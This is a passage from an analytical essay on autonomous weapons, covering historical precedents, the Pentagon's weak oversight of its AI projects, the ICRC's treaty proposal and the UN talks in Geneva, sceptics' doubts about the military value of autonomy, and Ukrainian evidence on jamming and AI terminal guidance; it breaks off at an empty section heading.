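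These limits did not cap the size of a minefield. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between the Orkney Islands and Norway to close the North Sea's northern exit to German submarines. Each mine could stay within its own small area while the field crossed an entire sea. The same could happen with drones if an army issues thousands of narrow orders. Mechanical limits can also fail. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Turkish and Romanian navy divers disposed of mines adrift in the Black Sea.

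Homing torpedoes posed a problem closer to that of the jammed drone, because they steered towards the sound of a ship after leaving their crew's control. The American Mark 24, which aircraft dropped on submerged submarines from 1943, broke off its pursuit if it rose above a depth of about 12 metres. It could not tell a submarine from a surface ship, but surface ships do not sail at that depth, so the depth limit substituted for recognising the target. The German acoustic torpedo of the same year began homing only after travelling about 400 metres from the submarine that fired it, and crews dived and kept silent to avoid attracting it. Limits like these work best where civilians cannot be present, and few places on land meet that condition as well as the deep sea does.

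The precedent for giving commanders authority in advance, in case communications are lost, comes from nuclear weapons. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved advance authority for some senior commanders to use them, and his administration wrote detailed instructions over the next few years. The authority covered defence against attacks on the United States or its forces, and retaliation after a nuclear attack on the country. It applied only when there was no time to get a decision from the president or someone entitled to act for him. Eisenhower worried that a subordinate might use it foolishly. Days after John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that a commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

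Kennedy kept the authority in place, and Lyndon Johnson's administration replaced the instructions with a similar set in 1964. Eisenhower's successors found this emergency power hard to take back. From 1962, however, the United States began fitting locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe, so that soldiers could not use them without a code. No commander ever used the advance authority, but this is weak evidence that the limits worked, because the emergency they were written for never came. Eisenhower also delegated to officers, who could recognize a false warning and hold back, whereas a drone carries out its order even when the order no longer makes sense.

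### Whether the limits survive pressure

Critics expect the limits to loosen. A 3-kilometre box can grow to 30 kilometres, and a 25-minute limit can become a day, without anyone abandoning the principle that a person decides in advance. An army under attack has strong reasons to widen the limits, especially if narrow ones cause it to miss targets.

The Pentagon's own capacity to check its systems gives the critics some support. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. They included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the GAO surveyed one official from each project:

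- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after its deployment.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the office that helps projects apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*,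 but it had done neither by 22 October.

The survey covers ten projects, about 3 per cent of the total, and does not show how many of the ten are autonomous weapons. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the principles, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about later monitoring. The principles come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that they are not a binding instruction. The findings therefore do not show that anyone loosened a limit on a weapon.

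They do bear on the directive, however, because its senior reviewers must check that an AI weapon is consistent with the same plan for responsible AI, and almost half of that plan's tasks were incomplete. Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must also confirm that a monitoring regime exists, which three of the ten officials could not do for their projects. The check on limits may therefore become a formality even if the rules stay the same.

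The rules also show signs of pressure. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and accepts that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

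In September Hegseth told the armed forces to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and to treat delay itself as a risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo also bars services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. That restriction could simply remove duplication, and the memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons, but it does give reviewers less time to find problems.

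Supporters of advance authority can reply that human approval of each attack also weakens, because operators are under pressure to go along with the machine, as Hoskins argues. A drone's time limit and boundary work the same way on every flight, and a written order leaves a record that investigators can compare with what the drone hit. This is a good answer for a single flight, but the commander can write a wider order before the next one, and the directive sets no numerical limit that would stop her.

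## The case for keeping the decision to attack with people

The Pentagon can loosen its own limits on autonomous weapons at any time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, therefore wants states to set limits by treaty and ban some of these weapons outright. Human Rights Watch, more than a hundred governments and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also want binding rules. They argue from law, morality and responsibility, and these arguments do not all support the same rule.

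### Judging an attack before it happens

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, sets three main tests for an attack. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, and to cancel it if they learn that the target is not military.

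The facts that decide whether an attack is lawful can change until the moment of impact, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that the attack begins at activation, because no person can make the legal assessment afterwards. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The paper argues that a commander can do this only if strict limits on the weapon leave few possible outcomes.

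The ICRC's position is less strict than a rule that a person must approve each attack. Like supporters of pre-delegated authority, it accepts judgement before launch, but only where that judgement can cover everything that might follow.

Some targets are easier to identify as lawful than others. A tank or a warship remains a military object from one hour to the next, but a bus that carries soldiers to the front in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. A weapon searching for trucks that soldiers have borrowed may hit similar trucks full of people fleeing. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that a Russian drone reportedly selected autonomously could have been a lawful target only because of how someone was using it.

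People are harder still to identify as lawful targets. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if he does it to help the enemy, but not if he does it for personal gain. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor like one about to fire. Some states treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, and others as a request to talk. An army that sent large numbers of autonomous weapons against infantry might kill every soldier, including those who tried to surrender.

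Proportionality raises a similar problem because the expected harm to civilians and the military value of the target can both change. Civilians may arrive near the target, and destroying a tank matters more during a breakthrough than after its army has begun to withdraw. A drone that can only recognize tanks cannot assess these changes.

An obvious objection is that armies have long used weapons that strike without a person choosing the target. An anti-vehicle mine explodes under whatever sets it off, and a ship's gun can pick out missiles by itself. If the law required a person to judge each target at the moment of impact, these weapons would be illegal, but states do not treat them as illegal. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026). Russia's delegate said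 in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the UN's machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The ICRC accepts that some weapons already in use are autonomous but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. It counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, and notes that states restricted them and later banned anti-personnel mines because they harmed so many civilians. Most other autonomous weapons in service attack military objects, away from civilians, and nearly all have a supervisor who can stop them. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already picked, so this kind of terminal guidance is not evidence for either side.

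This answer counters anyone who cites a ship's gun to justify a drone over a town. Those who give it also concede that existing law does not forbid autonomous weapons as a class. The history of mines supports both sides. States agreed to ban them, but Le Poidevin notes that some European countries have recently left the ban because of threats from Russia, much as one would expect from the argument from necessity.

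### Whether a machine may decide to kill

If software could recognise enemy soldiers perfectly and spare everyone else, most of the legal objection would disappear, but the moral objection would remain. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, an account of a meeting on the subject, lists the main themes as the loss of human agency, the loss of dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. On this view, killing someone is so serious that another person should consider the victim and carry the decision on their conscience. A weapon that fires at whatever matches a shape or a heat pattern reduces its victim to an object.

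The legal argument rests on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. It protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. The clause does not specify what public conscience requires for drones, and the ICRC leaves it out of its legal analysis.

Opponents can answer that many people already die in war without anyone having considered them. A gunner who shells a trench does not see the men in it, and a man killed by a shell dies with no more dignity than one killed by a drone. Soldiers also shoot the wrong people out of fear, exhaustion or revenge. If machines made fewer mistakes, requiring people to make the decision to attack would lead to more civilian deaths. Russia's delegate claimed in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war, but offered no evidence.

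The ICRC holds that a person always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, which weakens the slogan that machines should not decide to kill. The objection therefore has to be that no person decides to attack the particular victim. It does not apply to artillery in the same way, because a crew fires at a trench when someone believes that enemy soldiers are in it now. A soldier can also hold fire when the law would let him shoot, for instance at an enemy who is asleep. A drone that matches targets to a profile will not hold back in such cases unless someone has programmed it to.

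None of this answers the claim that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians. If they did kill far fewer, defenders of the moral argument would have to say that the manner of a death can matter more than the number of deaths, and many people would disagree.

The moral argument applies to weapons aimed at objects as well as those aimed at people. A drone that finds and destroys a tank by itself also kills the crew, without anyone having considered them. Campaigners who want to ban only the weapons aimed at people need the legal argument that a tank's status as a lawful target is stable and a person's is not.

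### Responsibility when nobody chose the target

Suppose a drone searching for howitzers hits a harvester and kills the driver. The commander ordered attacks on howitzers only. The engineers built software that is usually right, and officials approved it after tests. Nobody chose to attack the harvester, and a war crime generally requires that someone intended the harm or knew that it would follow, so a court might convict no one. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) concludes that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

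Governments can reply that the people who use the weapon are responsible for what it does. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN-backed Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and calls for a responsible chain of human command. A state can also owe reparation for unlawful acts by its forces even if no individual is guilty, and soldiers with rifles already make honest mistakes for which nobody goes to prison.

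But making the commander responsible does not give her the means to prevent the error. If she could not have foreseen it, the choice is between making her a scapegoat and punishing no one. The draft partly reflects this problem, since it calls on states to provide training and controls that operators can understand.

The argument that no one could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does depends largely on whether the commander who used it could have foreseen its actions. If she could, the ordinary rules of command responsibility can apply to her. If she could not, the case for banning the weapon as unpredictable is already strong. The responsibility argument strengthens that case, but it adds little to the case against a predictable weapon used far from civilians.

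### What a treaty would ban and what it would limit

The ICRC's proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Software that keeps learning after launch is the clearest example of the second kind, because using it could amount to "blind firing". The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, within limits on time, area and scale, and only where there are no civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off, or, "where necessary", they would have to destroy or disable themselves.

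Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* describes how Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, presented this structure to diplomats in 2021. It would treat weapons very differently:

| Weapon | Treatment under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself to a target its pilot marked | Outside the new rules |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles under supervision | Allowed, within limits |
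| Drones sent to find any tracked howitzer in a small area | Allowed only if the area is free of civilians and the drones meet the rule on supervision or self-destruction |
| Drone that searches for soldiers on foot | Banned |
| Drone whose software changes after launch so that its user cannot predict what it will attack | Banned |

The howitzer order shows where the ICRC's approach differs from the Pentagon's. The limits on target, time and area look similar under both. But the ICRC would be much more troubled by the possibility that a civilian car might drive into the commander's box. An American reviewer has to weigh that risk, but no rule requires the box to be empty.

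Jamming creates a second difference, because nobody can supervise a drone whose link is dead. The words "where necessary" could be read to let a timer that destroys the drone replace the supervisor, in which case the proposal would still allow jammed drones to hunt tanks in unpopulated areas. They could also be read to require a supervisor, which would ban the weapon that armies want when their links fail. The December 2025 draft is more permissive, since it provides for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation.

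The ICRC wants an early ban on autonomous weapons that target people, while armies still use autonomous weapons mostly against objects. It cites the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, which states adopted before those weapons spread. Supporters of a treaty would still have to show that inspectors could verify such a ban.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 the parties asked their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which postponed the decision on whether the rules would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

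Its draft relied on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the draft went further than the Pentagon by listing measures for states to take. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

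Successive versions of the text softened the phrase on human judgement and control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited weapons that operate without such judgement and control. By December 2025 the text called them "needed" and listed measures that states "should" take. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair also moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

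The July 2026 draft did not ban weapons aimed at people, and it had dropped an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) but still called the text a strong basis for negotiations. The group adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September. Austria's delegate complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and deletions, and France listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission among the missing elements.

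On the last evening, according to a machine-generated UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate", which suggests that the qualifier had been dropped. She said the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. The chair also recorded that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers themselves have identified, as it does in the Pentagon's directive.

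Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed a UN resolution in October that called for negotiations. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Türkiye had already rejected any step towards a binding treaty, and India had warned against stigmatising new technology.

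The conference's president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" that left the way open to a treaty, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

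States that want to move faster could also use Article 8 of the convention, under which any party can propose a new protocol and the UN secretary-general must call a conference if a majority of the parties agree. That takes 65 parties, and by August Stop Killer Robots counted 66 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Being ready to negotiate is a weaker commitment than voting to override Russia and the United States, and several governments that support talks, including South Africa, want to keep them inside the convention. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might write a separate treaty elsewhere. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did that, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the treaty.

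## The case that the military advantage is overstated

One group of critics, including scholars of war, engineers and some soldiers who fly drones, doubts that autonomous weapons would help much in battle. They argue from what works in combat rather than from law or morality, whereas supporters of a treaty want armies to give up some of these weapons even if they would help to win wars. If the doubters are right, an army that keeps people in charge of attacks gives up little, and the claim that restraint loses wars is wrong.

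### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay expect AI to make human judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement means deciding how much a good or bad outcome matters. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so armies will make many more predictions, and somebody will have to decide what to do about them.

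Suppose a drone's camera shows a lorry on a road behind enemy lines. The software puts the chance that it carries ammunition at 90 per cent, and otherwise it carries villagers leaving the area. The 90 per cent is a prediction. Whether it is high enough to attack depends on how much worse it would be to kill the villagers than it would be good to destroy the ammunition. If it is C times worse, the attack is worth making only when

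chance of ammunition > C ÷ (C + 1)

A commander who sets C at 5 needs 83 per cent and attacks, while one who sets it at 20 needs 95 per cent and holds fire. The laws of war don't reduce to one ratio, but they require a comparison of this kind. Better software can change the 90 per cent, but it doesn't determine C, which may change overnight if the enemy is about to attack or a ceasefire is close.

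If C were the same for every lorry, the commander could set it once and let machines apply it each time. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this, and they expect automation where people can specify their judgement in advance, with senior commanders making more of the decisions. An order that gives a drone limited authority before launch is one example. Where cases vary too much, each prediction needs a fresh judgement, and junior soldiers will have to make more of these judgements.

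Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics and administration. They expect people to keep strategy and command, where the data are poor and the goals contested. A weapon that searches for targets may have a clear goal but poor data. They consider this combination risky because the machine pursues its goal even when it has misidentified what is in front of it, and so might fire on civilians or friendly troops. The enemy will also try to make the data worse, by inventing tactics that the software was not trained on or by corrupting its training data. They therefore think that wars fought with AI could drag on inconclusively, while others fear that such wars will speed up and escalate by accident.

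The American war against Iran partly supports this argument. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000, according to an official. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right and comparable with the strike count, finding targets no longer limited the campaign. Steckler judges that the campaign still struggled to produce favourable strategic results. Other factors may explain this, though, and there is no way to know how the war would have gone without the software.

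A drone that has lost its link to jamming cannot consult a person, however valuable human judgement is. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is also compatible with people making that judgement before launch, and their later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), holds only that AI is no simple substitute for human decisions. Their reasoning is therefore a stronger objection to hyperwar, in which machines run the battle, than to a drone that searches a small area for one type of gun. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that armies are more likely to use AI in settings with established institutions and procedures. An air-defence post fits that description better than a front line where the situation changes by the hour.

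### Whether drones have transformed war

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that any new weapon changes war as much as its supporters claim, because armies adapt to it. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), he argues that heavy tank losses there don't show that drones and guided missiles have made tanks obsolete, as many people concluded. Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half the tanks they had started with in the first year and a half of the war. But few people called the tank obsolete when Germany lost 113 per cent of its opening stock in 1943, counting replacements, or when Britain lost 98 per cent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918.

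Biddle also estimated how deadly artillery had become now that drones were finding its targets. Assuming that artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties, and using Ukraine's estimate of the total, he calculated about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as the continuation of a steady, century-long rise. Soldiers had spread out, dug in and hidden, and the Russians had learned to jam the satellite signals that guided American rockets.

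Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about air warfare. They studied the wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, all of which enthusiasts had cited as proof of a drone revolution. Since at least the 1960s, they argue, aircraft and air defences have competed to hide from and find each other, and drones have joined this contest without ending it. Drones remain vulnerable to jamming and air defence. They also need expensive supporting equipment and skilled crews, so they do not let a weak army match a strong one cheaply. The study covers only long-endurance drones of more than 600 kilograms, not the small drones now widely used in Ukraine.

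Part of Biddle's evidence, a calculation that attributes 85 per cent of casualties to artillery, is also out of date. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written for the Australian Army's research centre, attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 per cent of Russian equipment lost or damaged to small drones. Even *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), a sceptical essay, puts their share of casualties at up to 70 per cent in some parts of the front. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones now give an army the effect of mass, which undermines the principle of concentrating forces. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a "revolution in military affairs", the strategists' term for a structural change in how wars are fought.

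Biddle's claim about adaptation holds up better than his numbers. Drones have become the main killer, but neither side has used them to break through. Nick Carter, a former head of the British armed forces, compares them in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026) to the tank, which arrived in 1916 but helped to decide battles only in 1918, once armies had learned to combine it with infantry, artillery and aircraft. He writes that drones cannot yet take and hold ground, and that Ukraine relies on them partly because it lacks shells and infantry. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's recent improvement more to integrating drones with infantry and artillery than to better use of the drones themselves. According to Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, Michael O'Hanlon thinks drones have revolutionised the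 close fight along a static front but can only partly replace manoeuvre.

But this debate is about drones, and people fly nearly all of them. The evidence Molloy and Davis report, like Hegseth's case for quantity, supports having more drones, whether people or machines choose the targets. If Biddle is right, autonomy will probably give an army an advantage at first, but much of that advantage will disappear as the enemy adapts. Jamming is one such adaptation. Autonomy counters it, and the enemy would then counter autonomy, perhaps with decoys. An advantage that lasts six months can still be worth having if the army can exploit it in that time, but Biddle's argument makes it less likely that an army without autonomy is bound to lose.

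### Why units leave the software switched off

Some of the people with the most to gain from autonomous targeting have tried early versions and been disappointed. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, said around the summer of 2025 that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. His unit found it most useful when the target was already burning. A pilot in another brigade said it worked poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground. Both accounts come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

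In the same article Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, says that AI targeting works best 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed targets such as radars and jamming stations. Units generally avoid it at the front because of the risk to their own side. Suppose the software tells friendly vehicles from enemy ones correctly 95 times in 100. Far behind enemy lines, where perhaps one vehicle in 100 is friendly, about one in 1,900 of the vehicles it marks as hostile would be friendly. At the front, where one in three might be friendly, the figure would be one in 39, almost 50 times as high. Commanders therefore have a military reason to avoid it there, as well as any legal one.

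Price put other units off, and some pilots decided they would rather spend the money on another drone. Ukrainian forces first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the drone software company Twist Robotics. He blames a company that sold cheap kits without training, although he has a commercial reason to criticise it. A simple targeting module costs about $150. On a $500 drone, it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by 30 per cent, such as from 20 hits in 100 flights to 26. That is a small improvement, which suggests that the early kits were very poor.

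The same worry about errors appears in more recent Ukrainian accounts. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone, develops a fault and becomes a threat to friendly troops or civilians. He expects armies to need operators for years. Irina Terekh, who runs the weapons maker Fire Point, says in the same article that a person should make the final decision, although her company sells long-range drones and could profit from promising more autonomy.

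Officers' reluctance is weak evidence by itself, because officers have often been wrong about drones. In 2016 the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre rejected calls for more unmanned aircraft, partly because they would take money from manned ones. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing helicopters with an ageing drone that other units were leaving at home. In Ukraine, he reports, some leaders at first resisted the small piloted drones that now do most of the killing. Volkov's and the pilot's complaints are stronger evidence because they describe specific failures that engineers can check.

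### What better technology would fix

These critics accept some uses of AI on weapons. Fire Point uses software to compare the ground with a map and correct a drone's course at the end of its flight. Steckler counts terminal guidance and navigation without satellites among the real advances in Ukraine, though he notes that American weapons have had versions of both for decades and that only the price and scale are new. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes a similar division of work, in which people still fly the drones by hand and neural networks steer the last stretch. According to the article, full autonomy may be technically possible, but armies are unlikely to want it.

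The remaining dispute is over the middle of the flight, when someone has to find and choose the target. The sceptics think software does this badly and that armies gain little by handing the task over to it.

Supporters of autonomy reply that the sceptics are describing immature systems. The complaints about puddles date from around mid-2025, and by March 2026 other soldiers in Volkov's brigade were saying that the Bumblebee drone worked with or without a pilot. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020, before the war in Ukraine gave both sides huge amounts of combat footage for training software. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has predicted that by 2027 people will be fully or partly removed from decisions about which targets to attack. Steckler himself thinks that sustained research may make many of the technical limits "evaporate".

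Weak onboard computers are the limit most likely to disappear. The best recognition models that run on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and models that reason about a scene run far too slowly on a drone. But chips improve every year, and both armies already fit Nvidia's small Jetson computers to some drones. Drones should also have less trouble with moving vehicles in future, since the problem comes partly from poor cameras and software, which engineers can improve.

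Lack of data will be harder to overcome outside Ukraine, because an army may have to fight somewhere that nobody has filmed. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars work, and it still needs remote operators for difficult situations.

Decoys will remain a problem because better recognition gives the enemy a reason to make better decoys. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood weapons and cloaks that hide body heat, and American marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Decoys fool human pilots too, so the relevant comparison is how quickly pilots and software adapt to new ones. A pilot who spots a trick can warn colleagues the same day. Engineers have to retrain the software, but a single update can then reach every drone.

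Better recognition would also reduce the danger to friendly troops. With software that is right 99 times in 100, the share of friendly vehicles among those marked at the front falls from one in 39 to about one in 200. Commanders could reduce the risk further by telling the drone where their own units are, but those positions change, and jamming can keep updates from reaching a drone in flight.

How much a commander values the villagers in the lorry is a different kind of problem. A language model might learn to guess her decisions from her earlier orders. That would still be a prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and it would be least reliable in a situation unlike any she had faced.

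## Does jamming force the machine to choose the target? Evidence from Ukraine

Jamming only forces armies to let machines choose targets if links often fail before the pilot has found a target and no other kind of link would work. Ukraine is the best place to test this, because both armies there jam heavily and build several million drones a year. But much of the evidence comes from people who make, buy or promote the drones.

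### Hit rates under jamming

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with drone makers for her 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Operators at the front told her that most missions with small first-person-view drones succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50 per cent. These are estimates from interviews, and the report gives no count of flights to support them. It also gives no success rate for places without jamming, so readers cannot work out from these figures how far jamming has lowered the rate.

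Bondar gives four reasons why drones miss. Pilots make mistakes under stress, partly because the picture can reach them two or three seconds late. Hills and buildings block the radio signal. Moving vehicles are hard to hit, especially when they cross the drone's path. And both armies jam the signal. Russian units protect valuable equipment with small jammers that have a range of 200 or 300 metres, and use powerful ones to cover much larger areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

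By these estimates, skilled pilots do two to five times as well as typical ones, which suggests that jamming causes only some of the misses. It may still cause a large share, since skill includes knowing where the jammers are and how to fly around them.

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew with a Ukrainian drone team for six months from late 2024. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes his essay for the website War on the Rocks, in which he called standard first-person-view drones "highly susceptible" to jamming and said he had arrived excited and left "a bit disillusioned". Jajcay was not selling anything, but he was describing one team at a time when very few drones could finish an attack without a pilot.

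### Terminal guidance since 2025

Russia was the first to try machine vision as a remedy for jamming. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) identifies the Lancet-3, in the second half of 2023, as the first Russian drone with the technology, and says Ukraine worked on it in response to drones losing their signal before reaching the target. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reports that Russia then apparently dropped the feature.

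With terminal guidance, the pilot still finds the target. When The Fourth Law demonstrated its module to CSIS, the pilot zoomed in on a moving truck and flipped a switch, after which one program tracked the truck and another flew the drone. The module costs $50 to $100. According to Bondar, software of this kind flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. That is enough to beat a small jammer that protects one vehicle. If the jammer has a range of 300 metres and the pilot marks the vehicle from 500 metres away, the software takes over about seven seconds before the drone comes within range and has to fly for only 11 seconds after that.

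About 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or half of one per cent, had AI guidance. Bondar warned that the real number might be much higher, and estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have it. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that by November 2025 Ukraine had dozens of AI guidance systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones. Fifty systems in 5,000 drones each would make 250,000 AI-guided drones, far less than half of a yearly output of several million.

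Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in an undated announcement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use and that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year. That increase could come entirely from flying ten times as many of these drones, so it doesn't show how often each one hits. The ministry also buys the systems and promotes them through Brave1, the government-backed programme for defence technology.

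The ministry's test is more informative. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits were enough to pass, and six companies did. If all seven systems were equally good, the hit rate that best fits this result is about 76 per cent, but any rate from about 45 to 96 per cent is plausible. The companies flew on a test range, and the ministry does not mention jamming, trees, decoys or smoke. The test shows that the software can steer a drone into a moving vehicle, but it does not measure how often the software would do so in battle.

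Soldiers who use terminal guidance mostly speak well of it. A pilot who goes by Mex told Reuters that he had attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and could not have hit it without the software. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, calls it quite useful because operators often lose their signal just before impact, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg's summary of a Business Insider report. Neither man sells drones, but people tend to remember successful strikes, and people in the industry told Reuters that the software often needs improvement.

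Mex also described a feature that makes steering harder to distinguish from choosing a target. Developers have trained the software on cars, motorcycles and other objects. He said that if he marks a point while the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the software will adjust to the car. In that case the pilot has chosen the car, and the software has only corrected his aim. But if two cars are close together and the link is lost, the software may determine which one the drone hits.

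### Does guidance triple the hit rate?

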